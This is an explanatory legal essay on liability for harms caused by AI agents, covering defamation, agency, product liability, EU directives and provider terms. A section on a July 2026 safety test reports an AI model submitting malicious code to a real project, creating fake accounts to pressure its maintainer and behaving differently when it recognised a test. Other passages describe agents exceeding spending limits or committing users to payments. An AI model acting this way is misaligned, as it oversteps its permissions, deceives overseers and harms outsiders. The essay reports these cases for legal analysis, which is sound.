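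That changes once the user finds out. Under an old American rule, a person who knows that defamatory material is displayed on their property and unreasonably leaves it there can be liable for its continued publication. The typical case was graffiti on a tavern wall. A court could well apply the rule to a review that the user can delete from their own account in seconds, so the clerk should write to the user at once, even if a lawsuit seems unlikely to succeed.

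English law is more favorable to the clerk on fault, because a publisher can be liable without having been careless about the truth. The clerk must still show serious harm to reputation. An English user would probably argue instead that they had not published anything, because they did not know about the review and had no reason to expect one.

### Could the user be liable as an employer is?

The clerk would not have to prove that the user was at fault if vicarious liability applied, as it does when employers are held liable for torts their employees commit within the scope of employment. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement of Agency, an employee acts within that scope when doing assigned work or anything else subject to the employer's control. An independent course of conduct falls outside it if the employee does not intend it to serve any purpose of the employer. The employer remains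 liable for a small departure from the job, which courts call a detour, but not for a complete departure, which they call a frolic.

If the user had employed a human assistant who accused the clerk to get the user a discount, the accusation would probably fall within the scope of employment. The user's ban on lying would matter little. If the assistant had posted the accusation because of an old quarrel with the clerk, the user could argue that the assistant was acting outside the scope of employment, on what the law calls a "frolic".

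Several parts of this rule fit software badly. Vicarious liability makes one party liable for a tort that another committed, but software is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort. A court could instead ask whether a human who wrote the same review would have committed one, much as Ayres and Balkin suggest. The scope test is harder to adapt because, as Cheong and colleagues observe, software has no personal purposes, such as pursuing an old quarrel. If every act of an AI agent serves the user's purposes by default, the user would be liable for all of them, including some that no employer would be liable for if an employee did the same.

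The rule also covers only employees, meaning people whose employer has the right to control how they work. A passenger who hires a taxi chooses the destination but is not liable if the driver hits a cyclist. A consumer who tells an AI agent to book a room looks more like the passenger, while a hotel chain that writes its AI agent's standing instructions, decides which systems it can use and reads its logs looks more like an employer. Baker McKenzie expects courts to consider factors such as the permissions, credentials and instructions that a company gave its AI agent. If courts extend vicarious liability to software, they will probably start with businesses, which profit from the AI agents they deploy and can spread the cost of accidents over many customers.

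Courts have long held businesses responsible for what their computers do. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by the Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman, collects several examples. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had renewed. In *Century 21 v. Rogers*, a case about a website that automatically copied property listings, a Canadian judge wrote, "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question." These cases defeat the argument that nobody is responsible for what a machine does. But they concerned contracts and copying, where a defendant can lose without having been careless, so they help the clerk less than the judge's sentence suggests.

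### What Air Canada's chatbot cost

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal looked for fault. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral in 2022. Air Canada's chatbot suggested he could buy a ticket at the regular price and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Another page of the airline's website stated the opposite, and the airline refused the refund. Moffatt claimed the difference at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

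His claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the information was inaccurate, that the airline had been careless in giving it, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The tribunal found for him on every point. The duty came from the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer. The tribunal found his reliance reasonable because the airline had not explained why a customer should check one part of its website against another.

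The tribunal called it "a remarkable submission" to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, because the chatbot was just part of the website. According to Daily Hive's *Air Canada ordered to pay customer after airline's chatbot misguided him*, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, 36.14 in interest and 125 in fees, which adds up to 812.02.

The tribunal had very little evidence for its finding of carelessness. The airline didn't tell it what kind of chatbot it was. Barry Sookman thinks the airline could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot, and could have argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent. The airline also seems not to have relied on any disclaimer in its terms, which a better-prepared company might do. Sookman later added that, according to an article in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, the chatbot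 did not use AI, which would mean that the most famous decision on AI chatbots is about ordinary software.

The clerk can cite *Moffatt* to argue that a defendant cannot avoid liability by blaming its software. The case does not help the clerk establish a duty of care, because Moffatt was the defendant's customer and the clerk is a stranger to the user. It would be more useful to a guest whom the hotel's own AI agent had misinformed about cancellation.

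### A software vendor as the employers' agent

*Mobley v. Workday*, a much larger case in California, concerns people who had little say in whether software would assess them. Derek Mobley says employers using Workday's hiring software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday, which had never considered hiring him, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

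American employment discrimination statutes apply to employers, a term they define to include an employer's agents. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, a law firm's analysis, traces part of the reasoning to a 1984 appeals decision, under which an agent can itself be liable if the employer delegated to it functions that employers traditionally perform. Mobley had alleged that employers delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday's tools, and that the software was "participating in the decision-making process" rather than just applying the employers' criteria mechanically.

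Under the court's theory, the employers' agent is Workday, a company that can owe duties and pay damages, although some summaries of the case describe the software as the agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* proposes a similar approach for literary agencies and their software.

No court has decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. The case has moved slowly:

- **May 16, 2025:** The court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join together in one age discrimination action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard at this stage as a low bar.
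- **June 2026:** The judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, according to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.
- **November 10, 2026:** Workday asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability.
- **March 9, 2027:** The court will hear the motion to break up the age group, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

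Workday says it only supplies software and did not itself reject anyone, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age group. These arguments could succeed even if the agent theory is right. If they do, applicants would have to sue individually, which few could afford.

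The theory would be hard to apply to the clerk's case, because it depends on a statutory definition of "employer" and defamation law has nothing similar. Mobley's main claim also requires no proof of intent or carelessness, because a hiring method can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group and the employer cannot justify it. People harmed by software do much better under laws that base liability on effects.

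### When the injured party is a website

Few American decisions concern AI agents directly, as Baker McKenzie noted in June 2026. The most important one so far involves Perplexity, whose shopping agent logged in to users' Amazon accounts at their request and bought things for them. In March 2026 a federal court ordered Perplexity to stop. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) explains that the users' permission was not enough, because Amazon had not authorized the access. The court thought Amazon was likely to succeed under federal and California computer fraud laws. Amazon also alleged that the agent disguised its activity as ordinary human browsing. By June the order was on hold pending an appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

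Amazon sued the provider rather than its own customers, and a hotel that wanted to keep AI agents off its website would probably do the same. But if the ruling stands, users cannot assume that sharing a password gives the software a right to use it, and those who send an agent to a site they know bans AI agents are taking a legal risk themselves.

### California's ban on blaming the software

California has barred by statute the kind of argument Air Canada made. Assembly Bill 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, and is now California Civil Code section 1714.46. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section covers the provider, a hotel that deploys an AI agent and an ordinary user.

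The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the defense that the ban removed, and cited Moffatt's case as one in which a defendant had tried it. Business groups opposed the bill because they feared it would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The final text expressly lets defendants present evidence on all three and raise any other affirmative defense. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim.

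If the clerk sued in California, the user could not deny responsibility by arguing that the AI agent acted by itself, but could still argue that they had no reason to expect a booking assistant to accuse anyone of theft. That second argument relies on nearly the same facts and would usually win, so the section does little for a clerk who struggles to prove fault.

The ban may matter more on causation. A provider might argue that the AI agent's unpredictable choice broke the causal chain between a careless design and the clerk's lost wages. That argument is very close to the banned defense, but the section also allows evidence relevant to causation. A sensible reading would allow the provider to show that something else caused the harm, such as a hidden instruction from the clerk's rival, but not to treat its own software's choice as an outside event.

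Connecticut has a narrower rule. Since October 1, 2026, employers there cannot defend against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of automated decision technology, Mills reports. The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing, but testing doesn't guarantee protection.

### An executive order about hackers

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, mentions AI agents once. Section 4 of the order, printed in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecutions of people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" for a criminal or unlawful purpose. That wording implies that a person is using the agent, but the order does not call AI agents tools or set a rule treating them as tools of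 their users, and it does not address who compensates a victim. By its own terms, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government or any other person.

The order also would not cover most unintended actions. The main computer crime offenses require the accused to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and the hotel guest did not. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) examines an AI agent that commits a crime while following a lawful instruction. The software cannot have a guilty mind, and the user and the developer may not have foreseen what it would do. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harms that learning machines cause and their makers cannot predict.

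Negligence law already leaves some victims uncompensated. If a careful driver has a sudden heart attack and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian may recover nothing from the driver. But the clerk's case is troubling because the user and the provider chose to use or sell the software for their own gain, while the clerk gained nothing from it and had no way to guard against it.

### A safety test that reached a real project

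In July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute described the episode in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

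If the maintainer had accepted the code and companies that installed the software had lost data, the institute would have been the most obvious defendant. It ran the test with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. It could hardly have called an attack unforeseeable, since testers examine models to find out whether they do dangerous things. Cutting the test off from the internet would have been an obvious precaution. If the test needed a live connection, the institute could have restricted what the model could reach. The institute is part of the British government, which people have been able to sue for negligence since 1947.

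A duty of care would again have been hard to establish, because many of the losses would have been purely economic and popular software can have thousands of users. A company with damaged equipment would have had a better claim than one that lost a week's sales. The maintainer, who had to deal with the fake accounts, might have had no negligence claim, because wasted time and annoyance are not usually enough.

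Claimants could also have sued Anthropic for supplying a model that behaved this way. Anthropic would have answered that the normal safeguards were off and that developers discover such behavior through outside testing. That defense seems fairly good if Anthropic had reason to believe the institute would contain the model, but poor if it knew the test would run on the open internet.

In follow-up work, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Writing "do not harm anyone" in an instruction, or asking the AI agent beforehand whether it would harm someone, is therefore a weak precaution. Limiting which accounts the agent can use protects strangers much better. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario,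 but they also described it as a test more often, so it is hard to know how they would behave in ordinary use.

### Dividing responsibility by the harmful step

Most of these rules require a court to decide who contributed what to a long chain of instructions and actions. Yao proposes a method for doing this, based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan and act together. People who share a plan intend each other's part in it and adjust to each other as they go. AI agents imitate this well enough that users trust them as partners, but the software may be following a plan that the user never agreed to. Yao would have courts read the log of the interaction, find the step that did the damage and ask how it related to what the user had authorized:

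| How the harmful step came about | Comparison in existing law | Who mainly answers, according to Yao |
|---|---|---|
| The user directed the software step by step | A tool | Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings decide |
| The user set a goal and the AI agent chose the means | An independent contractor | The provider or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
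| The AI agent gave advice and a person acted on it | A professional who relies on a consultant | The provider if it hid the uncertainty, the person if they ignored clear warnings |
| The AI agent pursued a goal the user never set | An employee on a frolic | The provider, without proof of carelessness |

To classify a step, a court would check whether the user had set an overall goal, whether a recorded chain of smaller goals and actions connects that goal to the step, and whether the user's permissions covered the step. It would also ask whether the AI agent took a high-risk step without confirmation, such as one that is irreversible or affects an outsider.

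One of Yao's examples resembles the hotel booking. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organizers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao treats the sponsorship as a means the agent chose to reach its user's goal. Responsibility would then fall mainly on whoever built or deployed an agent that could make such a commitment without a spending cap or the user's confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent general authority to make payments, he would bear part of the loss.

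The accusation against the clerk would probably fall in the same row of the table, since the AI agent made it to get a better price. Posting it crossed a high-risk boundary, so the provider should have built in a confirmation step. Yao would let a provider reduce its share by showing that the user knowingly chose an autonomous mode. But permission to "send replies autonomously" would not excuse a design that lets software invent and publish accusations about people. Some coding agents already ask before they edit files or run commands, and Yao wants AI agents to do the same before they spend significant money or publish factual claims about somebody. Yao also wants them to check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, show how uncertain their advice is, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter.

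The framework is especially practical because it lets courts assess each step separately. A user can be responsible for giving an AI agent a review-site login without being responsible for every word the agent wrote there. The framework also directs courts to facts they can check, such as whether a confirmation screen existed.

Yao's legal comparisons are weaker. The rule on independent contractors explains why the person who hired a contractor is not liable, but the injured person can still sue the contractor. With an AI agent there is no contractor to sue. Yao puts the provider in the contractor's place, by analogy with a company that supplies dangerous tools. This step needs a justification that the contractor rule doesn't supply. The frolic rule has the same limitation, because it releases the employer without making anyone else strictly liable. In both cases, the argument for making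 the provider pay comes from product liability law.

The contractor comparison could also reward users for not supervising their agents. If users are liable for means they control, a user who reads every message before it goes out takes on more risk than one who reads none. Kolt mentions this danger in connection with agency law. Yao answers that a user who knowingly accepts broad autonomy bears a larger share of the fault. This reduces the problem, but courts would still have to decide what an inattentive user knew.

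Relying on the log is also difficult because the company most likely to be liable often controls it. Yao would let courts presume the worst when records are missing or selective. That is reasonable when the provider keeps the records, but it works less well when the AI agent runs on the user's own computer and the user has deleted the history. Even a complete log might not be enough to tell whether the attack on the software maintainer was a way to get code accepted or a new goal, and whether the victim has to prove carelessness depends on the answer. Yao concedes that nobody has tested the framework against actual judgments, and that users may get used to clicking through confirmation requests.

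The framework also doesn't decide whether a deal is binding. Heyneman's dispute was with organizers who wanted their money, and a finding that the provider was mainly at fault would not have settled their claim. He would have had to pay, or persuade a court that no contract existed, and then pursue the provider for his losses. The clerk doesn't face that complication, but would have to show either that the provider was careless or that its AI agent was a defective product.

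## When must the company that built the AI agent pay?

The user gave the AI agent one sentence of instructions, which included "at most $400", while the provider chose the model, its training, its default settings and perhaps the hotels it searched first. That is a good reason to make the provider pay for the suite, but American law gives it little weight when the user has lost only money. Product liability law mainly compensates injuries and damaged property. The provider's terms usually limit what the user can recover under the contract, though they don't bind the clerk.

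### Shadow principals

In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the companies that design, build and market AI agents. Lee argues that these companies have a persistent and extensive, though incomplete, influence on what an agent does while it is supposedly acting for its user, and that users can see little of this influence. Three months earlier, in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) had used the same term for a wider group that includes platforms and advertisers.

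In the hotel example, the provider decides whether the $400 limit is a hard cap or just text that the model reads. It also chooses the default settings, which many users never change, including whether the AI agent asks before it buys something non-refundable. An update can change how the limit works or what the defaults are, so an AI agent that asked about expensive bookings in October might stop asking in November. Commercial ties can also affect what the AI agent buys, as when it chose the $390 room over an identical $350 one because of a commission.

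Agency law has no category that fits a company with this kind of influence. If the provider were a principal whom the AI agent had not mentioned, the hotel could bill it for the suite, but that makes little sense because the provider never wanted a room. If the provider were the user's agent, it would owe the user loyalty, but a company that only supplies software can deny that it agreed to act for anyone. A human agent can serve two principals with conflicting interests if both know the facts and consent, but few users know enough about a provider's deals to consent to them. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Lee argues that courts therefore have no clear basis for imposing on developers certain duties that would protect users and outsiders.

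Lee wants to adapt agency law. Product liability law cannot help the user who overpaid by $40, because nothing unsafe happened, but a duty of loyalty would. One objection is that every manufacturer influences how people use its products, and nobody calls a carmaker the driver's principal. But a carmaker doesn't earn a commission based on where the driver goes. The idea of a shadow principal seems most useful for commercial ties and least useful for ordinary design mistakes, where other law already applies to the manufacturer.

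There is also an economic argument for making providers pay, which doesn't depend on agency law. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, discuss the theory that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. Users are badly placed to judge whether an AI agent has a defect, and often can't fix one they find. Providers reply that they can't predict what people will use their software for, so they can't estimate the risk. Gabison and Xian suggest that the two sides could divide the risk by contract once lawmakers and courts have made clear who is liable by default. That could work between a provider and a hotel chain, but a consumer who clicks "I agree" doesn't negotiate the terms.

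### What counts as a defect

Under American product liability law, anyone harmed by a defective product can sue any company in the supply chain. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, like a car with a cracked weld. It has a design defect if the design itself is unsafe, and a warning defect if the instructions or warnings are inadequate.

Manufacturing defect claims are the easiest to win, because the manufacturer's care is irrelevant, but they fit AI agents badly. Every user runs the same model, so an AI agent that ignores a limit on one run in a thousand has probably not departed from its design. A claimant would more likely allege a design defect. In many states this means showing that a reasonable alternative design, such as a confirmation step before the software posts an accusation about a named person, would have reduced the risk. Gabison and Xian note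 that this test resembles negligence. However, the court examines the product and its alternatives, which are easier for the claimant to prove than what the provider's engineers knew.

To bring a product liability claim, the claimant must first show that software is a product. Product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts usually judge services by the standard of reasonable care. Gabison and Xian think software has features of both, and that AI agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. If courts accepted this, providers could face a less strict rule for their most autonomous software, which users are least able to supervise.

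American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product under product liability law. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product, although two readers who relied on it had needed liver transplants. The court suggested that software might be a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), brought by the mother of a teenager who had died by suicide, a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

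On that distinction, a complaint that an AI agent lacks a confirmation step is about design. The clerk's complaint is partly about words, so the provider would argue that it belongs under defamation law. The clerk might lose there too. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The court found no proof that OpenAI had been negligent, and noted its warnings about mistakes. But the journalist had not believed or published the answer, whereas the hotel suspended the clerk over a review that carried no warning and appeared to come from an ordinary guest.

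### Why the overspend is not a product claim

Even if a court decided the AI agent was a defective product, the user would probably not recover the $1,500 in tort. Under the economic loss rule, a buyer generally can't use negligence or strict product liability to recover money lost because a product worked badly, unless the product injured someone or damaged other property.

In *Seely v. White Motor* (1965), a man bought a truck for his business, and it bounced violently. The California Supreme Court let him recover his lost profits and the money he had paid, but only because the manufacturer had broken an express warranty. The court reasoned that manufacturers should be liable for injuries regardless of the contract, but that buyers can fairly bear the risk of losing money because a product performs poorly, unless the manufacturer has promised otherwise. The US Supreme Court took a similar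 view in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about ship turbines that had damaged only themselves.

The user could argue that the $1,900 was "other property" that the AI agent damaged, but this is unlikely to work, because almost any financial loss would then count as property damage and the rule would bar almost nothing. A fraud claim is a better way to avoid the rule. A provider that advertised a firm spending limit, knowing that the software often exceeded it, could be liable for lost money. Many state consumer protection statutes also let buyers claim for purely financial losses caused by misleading advertising.

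The rule makes sense for shipping companies, which can negotiate a warranty or a lower price. It is harder to justify for someone with a $20 subscription and fixed terms. Courts nevertheless apply it to consumers, so the user's best claim against the provider is usually for breach of contract.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. It treats AI developers as manufacturers and makes them liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It covers products supplied commercially, even free of charge, but not open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

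The directive also covers some cases where several companies build or sell an AI agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, even if another firm made it. If the model inside the agent is defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the model's maker or the agent's maker. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU are liable too.

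A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Suppose a user tells an AI agent about a severe peanut allergy, and it orders a meal with peanut sauce that puts the user in the hospital. The provider could not escape liability by arguing that the order was unpredictable, because the directive's introduction states that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can "develop unexpected behaviour". Nor could the provider rely on a list of warnings alone, because that is not enough to make an unsafe product safe.

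Under the 1985 directive that this one replaces, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. The new directive removes that defense for software the manufacturer still controls, including software it can update. The provider of a cloud-based AI agent therefore remains responsible for a bad update and for failing to supply one needed for safety. An outsider's involvement doesn't reduce this liability, so the provider still owes the victim full compensation if a stranger's hidden text exploits a weakness that makes the agent defective. A court can reduce the award if the victim was careless, for example by not installing an update.

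The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but has help with evidence that is in the provider's hands:

1. The claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the allergy warning and the order.
2. The court orders the provider to disclose relevant evidence, and can require it in an understandable form.
3. If the provider doesn't comply, the court presumes that the AI agent was defective. It does the same after an obvious malfunction, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
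4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The provider can try to rebut each presumption, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. These rules would also be useful in the United States, where a claimant in an AI case may need an expensive expert just to identify the defect.

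Providers also have a defense if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Arguing that nobody knows how to make models completely reliable would not meet this test, because a defect can be discovered before anyone knows how to fix it. There is already plenty of published research on AI agents that ignore their instructions.

### What Europe's rules pay for

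The directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Loss | Can the victim recover it under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm | Yes, with resulting costs such as lost income |
| Damage to property | Yes, except to the defective product itself or to property used only for work |
| An AI agent deletes a user's family photos | Yes, unless the user can restore them at no cost |
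| An AI agent deletes a company's customer records | No |
| An AI agent leaks a user's private data | No, though data protection law may apply |
| The $1,900 suite | No |
| The clerk's damaged reputation and wages lost during the suspension | No |

A claim over the hotel suite fails for two reasons. Overspending is pure economic loss, which the European Parliament and Council expressly excluded from the directive. Defectiveness under the directive also depends on safety rather than fitness for use, and a bad hotel booking is not normally dangerous. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same distinction, with the seller of an AI agent liable for physical or psychological harm but not for lost money.

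The clerk might recover compensation if a doctor has diagnosed them with depression as a result. It would then include income lost because of the illness, but not because of the suspension. The provider would probably argue that the false review was information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. The clerk could reply that the claim is about an AI agent that published without asking, not about a text that somebody bought and read. The clerk's argument seems stronger, but no court has had the chance to decide the question.

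*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) points out that the directive abolishes the old €500 threshold for property damage. Januschewsky, an Austrian communications specialist who builds apps with an AI coding tool, thinks the new liability will matter more than the EU's AI Act to small businesses that make their own software. It may well shock them, since even a developer working alone who sells an AI agent becomes a manufacturer with no upper limit on liability.

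### Late laws

The directive covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. An AI agent already on sale by then generally stays under the 1985 rules. But if an update or continued learning substantially changes the agent, the European Parliament and Council intended it to count as newly supplied from that moment. Providers that update their models every few months may therefore come under the new rules soon.

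Member states had until December 9 to put the directive into national law, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had prepared draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress. Since then:

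- Germany's parliament passed its law in the week of October 8, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).
- A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on January 1, 2027, about three weeks late, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).
- Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on December 4, Januschewsky reports.

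The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so an injured person generally can't rely on it directly against a company. If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, its courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may have a claim against the state.

National laws should be nearly identical, but Reed Smith found some differences. Finland will not allow the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect, which makes it one of the riskier countries for a provider. Finland and Sweden also propose wording that may make it easier for claimants to rely on the presumptions in complex cases. The directive doesn't clearly permit this wording, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

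### A faulty digital service

For an EU consumer who wants the overspend back, the relevant law is instead the Digital Content Directive of 2019. It requires digital services to match the contract and to perform as consumers can reasonably expect, taking into account public statements such as advertisements. It applies when the consumer pays, and generally also when they supply personal data that the provider uses commercially.

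An AI agent that accepts a spending limit and then ignores it is arguably faulty under this test. If a service falls short of what consumers can normally expect, the provider has to tell the consumer specifically about the shortcoming and get their separate, express acceptance of it. A sentence in the general terms saying that AI makes mistakes is not enough. It is less clear how reliable an AI agent has to be. A court might accept that no software is perfect and still expect a plain numerical limit to work every time.

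The main remedies are repair, a lower price or an end to the contract. Any refund is based on the price of the AI agent, not the hotel, so a user with a $20 subscription might get $20 back. Damages depend on national law. In Germany, a consumer can claim damages unless the provider proves that it was not at fault, and these could cover the whole $1,500. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that consumers pay for must be of satisfactory quality, and paid services must be performed with reasonable care and skill.

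### The AI liability rules that Europe dropped

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's proven fault had caused what the AI system did. The directive could have applied to lost money and damaged reputations wherever national law compensates them. It would have made causation easier for the clerk to prove, but it would not have made providers strictly liable. The clerk would normally still have had to prove fault, which is the harder part.

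The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The dispute resumed in October 2026, when socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

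Neither argument quite reaches the hotel booking. The new product directive already covers AI that causes the kind of damage an exploding charger does. What the withdrawn proposal might have helped with is financial and reputational harm. The AI Act, for its part, regulates companies and allows authorities to fine them, but it gives an injured person no general right to compensation. Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist member of the Parliament, discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left, including how to assign responsibility among the companies that build and supply an AI system, with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

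### What the provider's terms allow

For an American user, the terms of service often matter more than any of these laws. OpenAI's US terms of December 2024 limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's consumer terms of October 2025 set the limit at the greater of $100 or six months of payments, and they made users responsible for actions the software took on their input. Google's general terms of May 2024 set it at the greater of $200 or 12 months of fees. Providers often revise their terms, and the version in force when the AI agent made the booking applies.

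With a subscription of $20 a month, a user who proved a breach of contract could therefore recover at most $240 (16% of the overspend) from OpenAI or Google, or $120 (8%) from Anthropic. A user of a free version could get $100 or $200. Either user might get less, because the terms also exclude various indirect losses and make few promises about quality that a provider could break.

OpenAI's terms sent most disputes to individual arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a lawsuit, unless the user opted out within 30 days. They made an exception for small claims courts, which can easily handle a $1,500 dispute and don't require a lawyer. The terms' ban on class actions hurts users more when an AI agent costs each of them very little. If a million users each overpaid by $40 because of a secret commission, they would lose $40 million in total, but hardly anyone would bring a case over $40.

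OpenAI and Google required business users, but not consumers, to indemnify them against certain claims by outsiders. A travel company whose AI agent accused the clerk might therefore have to pay. The cap on damages would not reduce the clerk's claim, because the clerk never agreed to it.

None of the three companies promised in its terms to refund a purchase that broke the user's limit. Yet all three have promised to protect paying business customers against some copyright claims over their models' output. Large customers wanted that promise before they would buy, and the providers chose the training data that created the risk. Providers also control whether a spending limit is a hard cap, so a similar guarantee for recorded limits would be reasonable, although individual consumers have less power to demand one.

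### Which terms would a court refuse to enforce?

American courts often enforce caps on damages if the user had fair notice of the terms, but they make exceptions. In California, a company can't use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud or deliberate wrongdoing, and courts generally won't enforce a waiver of liability for gross negligence. The California Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that a company can't cap damages for deliberate harm either, though it can still limit what it owes for an ordinary breach of contract.

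A provider would therefore probably keep its liability cap if its AI agent simply missed the $400 limit, but it would be much more likely to lose the cap if it secretly steered users toward expensive hotels for a commission. Users can also argue that a term is unconscionable, meaning extremely one-sided and imposed without any real choice. That argument sometimes defeats an unfair arbitration procedure. It is weaker against the ban on class actions, because the US Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that federal law prevented California from treating such bans in consumer arbitration agreements as unconscionable.

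European consumers are better protected. A 1993 EU directive makes unfair standard terms non-binding on consumers. It lists examples of terms that may be unfair, including those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when a company fails to perform. A $100 cap on a $1,500 loss would be open to challenge under that rule. For injuries and other damage covered by the new product directive, neither a contract nor national law can limit the provider's liability to the victim.

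### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would bring American law closer to the European approach. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on September 29, 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, the bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law when one causes harm. That would end the argument over whether software is a product, at least for these claims.

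The proposed AI LEAD Act would let claimants sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express promise, or selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The bill would also restrict unconscionable waivers of liability, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, so some providers' terms might be unenforceable. Courts would be allowed to infer a defect in some incidents, whereas a European court would be required to in a comparable case. A business that deploys an AI system would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*.

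Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a law firm's analysis, adds that state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue too. Claimants would have four years to sue. The act would also cover harm that happened before it became law, which the firm thinks could raise concerns about fairness and due process. The act would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

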